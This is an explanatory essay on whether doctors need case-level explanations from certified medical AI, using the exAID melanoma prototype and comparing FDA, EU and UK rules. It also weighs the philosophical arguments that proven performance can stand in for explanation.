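# Whether clinicians need explanations from certified medical AI, and what a brief explanation should contain

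## Certified medical AI and the kinds of explanation it can give

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Older systems match a patient's characteristics against stored medical knowledge. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes newer ones as applying AI models trained on data from other patients. Many of these models are deep neural networks, which compute an answer from a very large number of numerical weights that nobody can read as a line of reasoning. Even if a regulator has judged such a system safe and effective, the doctor using it may see a recommendation without any reasons for it. Doctors, engineers and ethicists disagree about whether the doctor needs an explanation and, if so, how detailed it must be.

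The research prototype exAID (Explainable AI in Dermatology) shows what such grounds can look like. A team at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) built it with support from the university dermatology departments in Münster and Düsseldorf, and DFKI presents it as a showcase for clinical practice and teaching. It works with an existing classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer. The classifier takes a dermoscopic image, a magnified picture of a mark on the skin, and labels it "melanoma" or "nevus" (an ordinary mole). exAID adds reasons for that label without changing it.

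### How exAID produces its reasons

exAID takes its vocabulary from the seven-point checklist, a list of visible features that some dermatologists use when judging by eye whether a lesion is malignant. Its terms are typical and atypical pigment network, streaks, regular and irregular dots and globules, and blue-whitish veil.

The underlying network was trained only on images labelled with a diagnosis, not on any of these features. The developers therefore look for the features inside the network after training, as Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2022) explain in *ExAID*. For example, they take images that experts have marked as showing or not showing streaks, run them through the network, and record the internal activity that each image produces. Then they train a simple linear classifier to separate the activity from images with streaks from the activity from images without them. The direction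 that separates the two groups is the concept activation vector for streaks. If *f(x)* is the activity that a new image *x* produces and *v* is the vector, the score for streaks rises with the product *f(x)·v*.

Rules turn the scores into text. Two thresholds sort each feature into absent, moderate evidence or strong evidence. The software also computes the slope of the predicted diagnosis along *v*, which shows whether slightly more "streakiness" in the network's activity would make the diagnosis more or less likely. Features that count against the diagnosis go after the word "despite". An explanation might read "melanoma, with strong evidence of streaks, despite regular dots and globules". It gives only the direction of each influence, because Lucieri and colleagues had no meaningful way to scale its size.

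Last, the software makes a heat map for each feature. It blurs one patch of the image at a time and records how the feature's score changes. The map highlights the patches that affect the score most, so the doctor can check whether the software found the "streaks" where she would have.

The classifier was right on 88.9% of test images from the largest of its datasets, and on 78.4% of images from a public 2017 set with many image artefacts. The feature detectors seem less reliable, although their F1 scores are not strictly comparable with these percentages. The F1 score penalises both missed features and false alarms, and has a maximum of 100. On held-out images from their own sources, the detectors scored 78.7 for pigment network and 63.1 for dots and globules. On the 2017 set, the scores for streaks and pigment network fell to about 50, which Lucieri and colleagues count as failure.

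In their most interesting example, the network mislabelled a melanoma as a nevus, but the explanation listed streaks, irregular dots and globules and a blue-whitish veil after the word "despite". A dermatologist who read that would have good reason to look again. In another example, the network mistook a blue nevus for a melanoma, and the explanation was wrong too, reporting signs of a blue-whitish veil. The developers chose these examples, and no clinicians had yet evaluated the explanations in practice. The paper's claim that the interface's neutral design keeps users from leaning towards the proposed diagnosis is also untested.

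### The expert workshops

The year before, 35 experts had reviewed exAID's early design in three video workshops, as *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare* (Zicari, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) reports. They included doctors, philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists. Several of exAID's developers co-wrote the paper, so the review was a joint exercise rather than an outside audit.

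The experts first asked whether there was a real need for the system as its designers had presented it. The designers had started from the general problem that doctors do not accept opaque diagnostic software, and had set out to show that a neural network's output can be explained. The two dermatologists in the group started from the clinic, where every examination ends with a decision about whether to cut the lesion out. They cite figures showing that doctors remove between 6 and 22 lesions for each melanoma they find, so a tool that reduced needless excisions would help. They thought explanations could make such a tool more acceptable, since a doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion normally gets the reasons too. But they also wanted to know how good the second opinion was, on measures such as sensitivity and specificity. They added that dermatologists have no uniformly accepted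 set of dermoscopic criteria, and that some learn theirs on weekend courses or teach themselves, so exAID's checklist-style explanations may not suit all of them.

Experts in evidence-based medicine raised a harder objection, that some melanomas would never harm the patient and finding more of them is overdiagnosis. Zicari and colleagues cite an Australian estimate for 2012 that 54% of melanomas in women and 58% in men were overdiagnosed. The engineers had not considered this problem when they built the prototype, and the discussions led the DFKI team to redefine the system's main aim.

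The disagreements in the paper are about medicine, specifically whether a small excision is a small harm (the patient representative replied that only the patient can judge that) and whether early detection helps at all. The group agreed more about explanation. They took transparency in a tool like this to mean identifying the important drivers of a prediction in terms clinicians can understand, rather than following the mathematics. They did not discuss licensing, and they record no dispute over whether a certified system still needs explanations or how short an explanation may be.

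### The basic terms

Certification is official permission to market a system as a medical device for a stated use, such as a CE mark in Europe or clearance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States. It covers the safety and performance of the system as a whole, and a system can be certified without giving doctors reasons for individual pieces of advice. exAID had not been tested in a clinical trial and was far from certification, but *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* reports that 1,016 AI devices had FDA clearance as of September 2024.

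Part of the evidence for any such system is validation, which means testing it on patients whose data the developers did not use to build it. The drop from 88.9% to 78.4% shows why the choice of patients matters. The 2017 images contained artefacts that the developers had deliberately kept out of the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or equipment a system was tested on and those it is now used with, and a hospital can cause it by buying a new camera.

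exAID's sentence and heat maps are a case-level explanation: reasons for one piece of advice about one patient. System-level information consists of facts about the whole system, such as its training data, its accuracy and its limits. Zicari and colleagues report that exAID's training images included no darker skin tones and no lesions from the genitals, the nails or the lining of the mouth. A doctor with a dark-skinned patient needs that fact more than she needs a heat map, and no heat map would give it to her. In a survey of Swedish breast radiologists, *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, respondents said that both kinds would help them decide whether to trust an AI assessment. They wanted to know how the system had been developed, and they wanted to see what in the image had caused the risk score. Information about code and algorithms interested them less.

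exAID's explanations are also post hoc: a second method produces them after an opaque model has given its output. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, name decision trees and linear regression as examples, and cite a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods while staying as readable as an ordinary clinical score. Some systems fall in between. The one in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) first predicts whether each of several melanoma characteristics is present and then diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. A doctor can follow that last rule exactly, even though she cannot follow how the software recognises a characteristic in the pixels.

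Post hoc explanations raise the problem of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reports what drove the model's output. If a linear classifier can find streaks in a network's activity, the network has information about streaks, but its diagnosis may not have depended on that information. exAID's slope calculation is meant to show whether it did, but succeeds only partly because it gives the direction of the influence and not its size.

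An explanation's completeness, which is separate from its faithfulness, is how much of what drove the output it includes. exAID can mention only the few features on its list. If a hair across the lens decided the network's output, exAID's sentence could be faithful about streaks and still omit the hair.

Trust is a clinician's stated or felt confidence in a system. Reliance is what she does with its advice, which may not match the trust she reports. At the public hospital in Brescia, radiologists had an experimental system that scored lung damage on the chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients and offered an explanation map and confidence values on the reporting form. At first they could see the score only after making their own decision, but they asked to see it earlier because that fitted their workflow better. Allahabadi and colleagues (2022) note in *Assessing Trustworthy AI in Times of COVID-19*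 that the developers were still investigating whether radiologists blindly confirmed the scores or used them as a second opinion. Asking the radiologists how much they trusted the system would not have shown which they were doing. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

### What the doctor sees

Not every system offers an explanation. Of the four clinical tools that Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, compares, one has none. Where a system does explain itself, the doctor usually gets one or more of these:

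- A heat map is the patient's own image with colour over the regions that counted most, for instance a red patch on one edge of a mole.
- A feature attribution is a score for how much each input contributed to the output, often a short ranked list with glucose at the top and body mass index below it.
- A similar past case is an earlier patient's image or record next to the present one, with the diagnosis that patient turned out to have.
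- A counterfactual shows what would have had to be different for the advice to change: the same mole with a more regular border, now labelled benign.
- A written rationale from a language model is a paragraph of prose that reads like a colleague's report.

These forms overlap, since a heat map is often a feature attribution for pixels, but Cinà and colleagues argue that it matters a good deal whether the features are pixels or clinical values. A glucose value means something by itself, so a doctor who sees it singled out can consider whether that makes sense for this patient. Because individual pixels have no such meaning, a doctor who sees a kidney in a highlighted region has no way to know whether the software was responding to the kidney or to something else in the same place. exAID attempts to address this by naming the feature that each map belongs to.

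Explanations can also use synthetic examples. In *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2021) generate exemplars, which are synthetic lesions that the classifier labels the same way as the patient's, and counter-exemplars, which it labels differently. The doctor compares them and works out for herself which traits affected the label.

Written rationales are the newest of these forms. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) describes a system that detects medical concepts in the image, much as exAID does, and then has a version of the DeepSeek language model write a structured diagnostic report. The report is far more readable than a sentence generated by rules, but it is harder to verify because a language model can write a plausible clause that corresponds to nothing in the classifier.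 In exAID's text, every phrase corresponds to a score that crossed a threshold.

### Three positions

Certification does not settle how much critical review clinicians must still give an AI assessment, given that they remain liable for the decision. The Swedish survey ends with this question.

One view is that clinicians do not need explanations from a medical AI if its performance is proven. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a version of this view, that clinicians who are satisfied that a technology is accurate and reliable do not need an in-depth explanation of each recommendation. Supporters often cite aspirin, which doctors prescribed successfully long before anyone understood how it worked.

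Cinà and colleagues argue that explanations are still needed. They accept that every system should undergo thorough clinical evaluation, but say that validation alone cannot prevent a loss of human control. They also argue that a doctor who can see the reasons for a prediction may catch failures that the tests missed.

An intermediate view is that brief, incomplete explanations are enough. On this view, a doctor needs a short, intuitive reason that she can check against what she already knows about the patient, and it may leave out most of what went on in the model. exAID's single sentence, with its few familiar features for and against, is about as much explanation as she would need.

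## What certification checks and what regulators require to be explained

Most medical AI in the United States reaches the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, known as the predicate. Devices without a predicate and the highest-risk devices go through other routes with stricter requirements.

Showing equivalence can take very little clinical evidence. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, is a phone app that adults with type 2 diabetes use to work out how much insulin to take. The doctor first enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports her readings, and the software applies the rule. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app lists "Clinical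 Studies" as "Not applicable". The agency relied on usability studies with patients and clinicians, software documentation and a comparison with an earlier insulin program, the d-Nav System. That seems defensible for software that applies a doctor's rule, since the main questions are whether it calculates the dose correctly and whether people can use it without mistakes. A classifier that assesses moles without such a rule needs evidence that its assessments are usually right.

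For image software, that evidence often comes from stored images. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2023) catalogued 104 AI products for interpreting medical images that the FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Of these, 59% were triage products, which move suspicious scans up the radiologist's worklist. The core study that the FDA requires for a triage product is a standalone test, which measures how often the software's output is correct and does not require a clinician to use the software.

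McNamara and colleagues did not count trials of clinicians. Wu and colleagues (2021) came closer to doing so in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*. They report that 126 of 130 FDA-cleared AI devices had been evaluated only in retrospective studies, which use data that hospitals have already collected. Doctors can take part in such studies by reading old scans with and without the software, but the studies cannot show what doctors do with its advice in a working clinic, and evidence of that was rare.

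To carry a CE mark, medical software must meet the EU Medical Device Regulation, which requires a clinical evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. For the evaluation, the manufacturer assembles clinical data on its device or, under some conditions, on an equivalent one. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so it must be reviewed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated. Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence*, examined international and EU documents on diagnostic imaging AI and concluded that manufacturers can comply through a wide range of technical measures, some more effective than others. For example, EU law requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not specify a figure. It also does not generally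 require a trial with clinicians.

### A thousand lesions

Dermalyser, a melanoma tool for smartphones fitted to dermatoscopes, has a CE mark, and Dermatology Times reports that the tool's maker expects a US launch in 2027 if the FDA clears it. Suppose a hypothetical classifier of the same kind has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90 of every 100 melanomas, and a specificity of 80%, meaning it leaves 80 of every 100 harmless lesions unflagged. A clinic uses it on 1,000 lesions, of which 5% are melanoma.

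| | Melanoma | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 235 flagged lesions (19%) are melanomas, even though the software is performing exactly as certified. It also misses 5 melanomas among the 765 lesions it doesn't flag.

The 19% depends on *p*, the share of lesions that are melanoma. If *s* is the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of flags that are right is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)). In a general practice where only 1% of lesions are melanoma, the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag 207 of every 1,000 lesions, and 9 of those, about 4%, would be melanomas.

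Certification confirms those two rates, but it does not help the doctor tell the 45 from the 190, because the AI flags both groups in the same way. A case-level explanation would help only if it tended to differ between the two groups, for instance by naming a feature that the doctor can see is absent from a harmless mole.

### New clinics and new versions

The rates may not hold in a new place. Google's software for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, had performed at specialist level on stored eye photographs before clinics in Thailand began using it. Beede and colleagues (2020) visited 11 of those clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*. Nurses took the photographs, and only two clinics had a dedicated room that they could darken properly, so many pictures were too poor to use. As a safeguard, the software rejected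 pictures below a set quality, which in the first six months meant 21% of 1,838 images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, sometimes even though the nurse could see no sign of disease in the picture.

This is an ordinary case of distribution shift, because the developers had tested the software on better photographs than a busy clinic could take. A trial in a few such clinics would probably have exposed the problem. A heat map would not have, because the software gives no grade to explain when it rejects an image.

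Updates create another gap, because the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes that a manufacturer may make later without a new submission. UpDoc's plan has six categories of change, including a different maximum insulin dose, new dosing features for meals, and extra languages. The company must test every change, tell users about it, and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose.

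These conditions are harder to meet with generative AI, because the same question can get different answers and the product may run on another company's general-purpose model. The FDA opened a public discussion of such devices on 18 August (FDA, 2026). Its paper suggests a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on physician training, in which benchmark tests are followed by clinical confirmation. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper also discusses monitoring the underlying model after release. The paper is not draft policy. Comments closed on 19 October, and Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that there were hundreds.

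### The American exemption for software that shows its basis

US law does make explanation a condition of something, namely of escaping device regulation. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some clinical decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency reads the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

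1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG trace or the readings of a continuous glucose monitor.
2. It works from medical information of the sort clinicians use in patient care, such as a single lab result, a diagnosis or a practice guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

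exAID would fail at the first condition. The FDA counts dermatology images as medical images, so a melanoma classifier remains a device however well it explains itself.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the validation results, detailed enough for a clinician to judge whether they fit her patients. It also recommends showing her the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or corrupted input. In one of the agency's examples, software lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, describes how the patient's details match the criteria in the practice guideline, and indicates whether the record lacked any expected data. In another, software ranks chemotherapy drugs, gives the basis of the ranking and identifies the studies that most closely match the patient. The FDA also warns against information overload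 and recommends putting the facts most relevant to the decision first, with more detail available.

So the exemption calls for system-level information and some case-level explanation. It is less clear what a developer would have to disclose about a neural network. The FDA lists machine learning among the acceptable methods and says that complexity and trade secrecy do not justify omitting the background information. It also writes that a clear view of how the logic was applied to the patient "will aid" the clinician, but this wording does not require one. The document is non-binding, and developers may satisfy the statute in other ways.

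Software for urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption. The FDA reasons that a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review anything, and that haste increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from her weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid device regulation in practice, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Enforcement may have been looser than the rule. Bayesian Health (2026), announcing FDA clearance for its hospital sepsis monitor, claimed that continuous sepsis monitors had historically operated outside FDA oversight, though the company has an interest in describing its competitors that way.

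The FDA issued a revised text on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with the current one on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026) explains that the agency eased its enforcement for some of this software. Under the current text, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the agency made such changes without seeking public comment. The change makes the fourth condition more important, because a doctor can compare the options on a list but must judge a single recommendation mainly by its stated basis.

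Since January 2025, a separate US rule, the federal health IT office's HTI-1, has required electronic health record systems approved by the office to give users access to 31 "source attributes" of the predictive tools their vendors supply. These include the intended use, the training data and the validation results. A doctor can look up how a tool was tested, but the rule doesn't require an explanation of why the tool issued a warning about a particular patient. In December 2025 the office proposed dropping these requirements, so hospitals may need to check what their vendors still have to provide.

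### The EU AI Act and the payers

In Europe the AI Act adds its own duties to those of the Medical Device Regulation. Medical AI that needs a notified body's review counts as high-risk under the Act, which brings in two articles about the people who use it:

- **Article 13** requires a design transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", information relevant to explaining the output.
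- **Article 14** requires human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it.

Neither article requires a heat map or a reason for each result. A manufacturer could argue that a clear score with good instructions is enough. Nobody has tested that reading, because the duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

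Article 86 of the AI Act, which Parchmann and colleagues list among the EU's binding rules, gives people affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the organisation that used the AI. In a hospital, the person affected is the patient. The right applies only to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage but not most medical devices. A dermatologist therefore cannot use Article 86 to obtain an explanation of a melanoma classifier's output.

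Bodies that advise on paying for a device may ask for more than the law does. *Assessment of Performance, Interpretability, and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence–Based Health Technologies* (Farah, Murris and colleagues, 2023) describes the French authority HAS, whose 42 criteria for medical AI include explainability. Its assessors ask companies seeking reimbursement which parameters influence the output and how the company identified them. The paper also reviews seven sets of guidelines for assessing medical AI. All seven mention interpretability or explainability in some form, but none proposes a way to measure it.

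### The British workshops

The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), considered explanation in its AI Airlock, a programme that uses real products to work through regulatory problems. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, published in October 2025, records a March 2025 discussion between regulators, clinicians, academics and companies. It is explicitly not formal policy.

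The participants agreed that different people need different explanations. A regulator needs to know how the model behaves across all cases, while a clinician needs to know why it gave this output for this patient and whether that fits medical practice. The participants thought too much detail could lower a clinician's confidence and too little could lead to blind trust. They favoured a summary that the reader can expand. Their initial views differed, since the academics present had met users who were content to adopt a system on its performance alone.

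Their test case was OncoFlow, which suggests cancer treatments. One model extracts facts from the patient's records, a second matches them to guidelines and trials, and the clinician can follow the steps in a flowchart. Participants wanted the flowchart to show which data sources were missing. They also worried about information that records seldom contain, such as the patient's social circumstances and preferences. They were wary of SHAP and LIME, two common feature attribution methods, partly because the methods themselves need explaining.

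The report also cites BS/AAMI 34971, a British and American technical standard on managing the risks of machine learning. When a system is too opaque to explain fully, the standard calls for a justification and for measures to reduce the risk. This comes close to officially accepting unexplained devices, provided those conditions are met.

Another expert group convened by the MHRA asked whether opaque models are needed at all. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025) compared three models that predicted heart attacks from 10,000 synthetic patient records. They used AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had a heart attack above one who did not. The neural network, which needed post hoc explanation, scored 0.80. Logistic regression, an inherently interpretable model, scored 0.90, and a random forest, which combines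 many decision trees, scored 0.96. They argue that an interpretable model should be preferred if it performs as well as an opaque one. However, their data had 22 variables, such as age and smoking, and suited simple models, so the result is weak evidence about models that analyze images.

### Language-model advisers

At least one language-model chatbot for medical professionals, Prof. Valmed, has a CE mark in class IIb, the second-highest risk class. heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device* describes it as the first medical language AI in that class. VDE (2025), a German technology organisation that worked with the company on the approval, confirms that a notified body certified it. The chatbot searches a database of validated medical sources and gives references with its answers. Doctors can check whether a reference supports the advice, which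 is a safeguard, but the reference doesn't show why the model chose that source over another or whether it overlooked something in the question.

The American case is narrower and sets no precedent for a model that offers a doctor its own opinion. UpDoc (2026) calls its insulin app the first FDA-cleared software with a patient-facing language model. The FDA's summary mentions only a "Conversation Service", but the law firm Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles the conversation while a locked algorithm computes the dose.

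### How much certified products explain

McNamara and colleagues also recorded what kind of explanation each of the 104 products gave. Most often there was none, largely because triage products only flag a scan and by design do not mark the finding on it. Most products that gave an explanation showed a location, such as a box or a heat map. Five described the finding in words, five gave measurements, one showed similar reference images, and none offered a counterfactual. The count of locations overstates how many products explain their output, because for a product that detects lesions, the box is the output itself. The data end in October 2023, before written rationales from language models had become common.

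Certification therefore implies an explanation only of the system as a whole. The buyer can expect a stated intended use, instructions and some account of how well the software performed in testing. Neither FDA clearance nor a CE mark generally requires the software to give reasons for a particular piece of advice, and the US text that comes closest to requiring them covers software that needs no clearance. A doctor looking at one of the 235 flagged lesions may be given only the flag, without the reason for it.

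## The case that proven performance is enough

A dermatologist who gets only a flag can still know a good deal about the software behind it, such as how many melanomas it catches, how many harmless moles it flags and which patients its makers tested it on. Some philosophers, doctors and lawyers think she needs nothing more from it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Advice is valuable because it improves patients' outcomes.
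2. Rigorous testing predicts outcomes better than plausible reasons do.
3. Current case-level explanations do not reliably show why a model gave its output.
4. So clinicians should ask for evidence of performance, not for explanations.

In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Justin Blackman and Richard Veerapen sorted 34 papers by whether they supported or opposed requiring medical AI to be explainable. They found no consensus and no trend over the six years covered. The philosopher Alex John London and Luciano Floridi came up repeatedly as figureheads. London argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explainability. Floridi wanted explainability added to the four usual principles of medical ethics (autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice). Blackman and Veerapen mostly side with London, so they reply to critics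 as participants in the dispute.

### Better outcomes as the aim

London is concerned about patients harmed by inaccurate tests. Suppose a clinic replaced the mole classifier that finds 45 of the 50 melanomas in 1,000 lesions with a simpler model that doctors could follow but that finds only 42. Three more people would go home with an undiagnosed cancer, and the clinic would need to show what patients had gained in exchange. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" if there is no assurance that patients gain something from it.

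It isn't clear how often doctors must choose between explainability and performance. In Alattal and colleagues' comparison on synthetic records, the readable model beat the neural network. Blackman and Veerapen nevertheless think that, across algorithms as a class, requiring explainability can never improve performance and may reduce it. If *A* is the set of all algorithms that could do a task and *E* is the subset that people can understand, the best member of *E* cannot outperform the best member of *A*.

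This is true of the best algorithms that could exist, but developers work with limited data and settle for a good one. Restricting them to simple models can help, because a complex model may fit accidents of its training data that do not recur elsewhere. Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a fact about particular implementations and that developers have other ways to prevent it, but hospitals buy particular implementations. The set argument also has little force against post hoc explanations, which a developer can add without changing the model, as exAID's developers did. Such explanations would restrict the choice of model only if a regulator required them to match the model closely, since some models are hard to approximate.

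A more serious problem is that an accurate model may not improve outcomes. Doctors may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and Blackman and Veerapen quote critics who say that people respond differently to an algorithm than to a colleague. Several defenders of the position accept this and ask for better tests. Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), want regulators to examine how a system performs when its intended users work with it. They also want clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) recommends randomised trials of the AI together with the people who use it, but concedes that such trials suit AI less well than drugs because AI changes so fast.

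This makes "proven performance" a much higher standard than certification. Nearly all the FDA-cleared devices that Wu and colleagues examined had only retrospective evidence. Someone who accepts the whole argument should therefore be unhappy with many of the devices on the market, even if she doesn't want explanations such as heat maps.

When treatment is scarce, people also care about whether the procedure is fair, not only about outcomes. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that predicts kidney damage being used to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. A patient who is refused can reasonably want to know the rule. Babic and colleagues would therefore use an inherently interpretable model here from the start, accepting some loss of accuracy to make the procedure fair.

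### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

A structural engineer can say why a bridge will hold, but London thinks it is misleading to expect the same of medical experts, because doctors know the causes at work in a body far less completely than engineers know those at work in a bridge. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, but why it works remains uncertain. London traces the point back to Aristotle, who observed that people with experience but no theory often get better results than people with theory alone.

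London's most useful examples are treatments that had a convincing rationale and failed. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed this was false. Doctors also gave women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow, based on a plausible theory that turned out to be wrong. In a trial of beta-carotene for people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplement had more lung cancer and more deaths than those who did not, and the investigators stopped the trial early. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually had some biological reason to expect them to work.

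These cases are good evidence that plausible reasons cannot replace testing, but weaker evidence that a doctor who already has test results gains nothing from reasons. They also concern how a treatment works, rather than why it is recommended for a particular patient. A psychiatrist may not know how lithium acts on the brain, but she knows why she is prescribing it to this patient. A doctor given an unexplained AI recommendation may know neither how the system works nor what about her patient prompted the advice.

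London answers that doctors' own reasoning is often no clearer. A doctor adjusts a treatment for a patient's age, sex and other illnesses in ways that go beyond what trials have tested, and she may be unable to say exactly what she relied on. An equally qualified doctor might decide differently on the same facts. Researchers can at least test and improve software. The argument seems right as a complaint about double standards, though a colleague can question the doctor and sometimes change her mind.

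Critics of opaque models most often cite a case involving pneumonia. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network, though more accurate than the alternatives, predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model because they could see and correct how it handled asthma.

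London replies that the network's prediction was correct for patients who receive standard care, and becomes dangerous only when someone uses it for a different question, deciding who needs intensive care. His remedy is to specify the decision a system is for, test it on that decision, and discourage other uses. He adds that readable models have a danger of their own, because people may mistake an association for a cause. One system associated a negative cocaine test with hospital readmission, but a doctor who knows this still doesn't know how to prevent readmissions.

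This explains the error well, but not how anyone would discover it. Testing accuracy on past patients would not reveal it, because the predictions were right for those patients. A trial in which doctors used the score to decide on admissions might reveal it, but perhaps only after some asthmatic patients had gone without care they needed. Checking how the model uses asthma in its predictions is cheaper and safer than such a trial. But developers and auditors can do this, so the doctor on the ward need not.

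### Whether an AI trial transfers like a drug trial

Babic and colleagues describe medical AI as a credence good, something people use because they trust others who have checked it. Many doctors prescribe approved drugs without knowing how their trials were designed. They rely on the FDA's approval and on other experts' continued scrutiny.

A critic whom Blackman and Veerapen quote objects that drug trials transfer to new settings better than AI trials do. Researchers often assume that a drug's effect in a trial will carry over to ordinary practice, but an AI model can fail in another hospital in the same city because of distribution shift. In Thai clinics, for example, poor lighting made photographs unusable for Google's retinopathy software. The difference is one of degree, since doctors also treat patients who differ from those in drug trials, although a drug's effect doesn't depend on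 a clinic's camera.

Another critic says that a doctor would not prescribe lithium to a patient whose age or ethnicity was barely represented in the trials, and suggests that opaque AI leaves her unable to make that check. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can make the same check on opaque AI if she knows who was in the training data, without an explanation of any individual output. They add that a wrong answer can come with a rational-looking explanation, so explanations do not guarantee that a model will work elsewhere.

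Their reply works well for Google's skin app, DermAssist. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, only 46 of the 16,530 training samples for the underlying model, and only 1 of the 4,146 validation samples, came from the darkest of six skin types. A doctor who knows those numbers can see that the overall accuracy figure is almost no evidence of how well the app works for a patient with very dark skin.

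The reply is weaker for the Thai clinics, because a nurse could not have told from the patients' age or ethnicity that the room was too bright. The comparison has to include equipment and working conditions, and nobody will have thought to record some of the differences. A hospital can run a local test, but that takes many patients. If 5% of lesions are melanomas, a clinic has to follow up about 1,000 lesions to collect 50 melanomas. Even if the software found 45 of them, the result would be compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 79% to 96%. So the critics are right that evidence from one setting applies less reliably to another for AI than for drugs. The most direct implication is that AI needs more testing in more places, which defenders of the position already want. Cinà and colleagues instead conclude that the comparison with drugs does not justify doing without explanations.

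### What current explanations fail to show

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, examine the claim that explanations will make medical AI transparent and earn health workers' trust. Their best-known objection is to heat maps. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, summarises it as an "interpretability gap": a heat map of a lung image shows which areas mattered to the model but not what about them mattered.

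If the highlighted area contains a shadow that suggests pneumonia, a doctor will probably assume that the model responded to the shadow, because people tend to read their own views into ambiguous evidence. She then takes the map as independent support for her opinion, though it may not be.

McCradden and Stedman (2024), in *Explaining decisions without explainability?*, add that heat maps can highlight irrelevant areas along with relevant ones, and that a model can produce the same map for patients with very different clinical facts. They make the same general criticism of feature attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME, and conclude that none of these is proven to explain an individual prediction.

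Babic and colleagues explain why post hoc methods are prone to this. Developers typically train a second, simpler model to imitate the outputs of a black-box model. The second model learns from the black box's predictions, not from the original patient data. The doctor then receives the simpler model's reasons as an explanation of the black box's answer. The imitation cannot be perfect, or the black box would be unnecessary. Even where the two models agree, they may have reached the answer differently, just as two doctors can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons.

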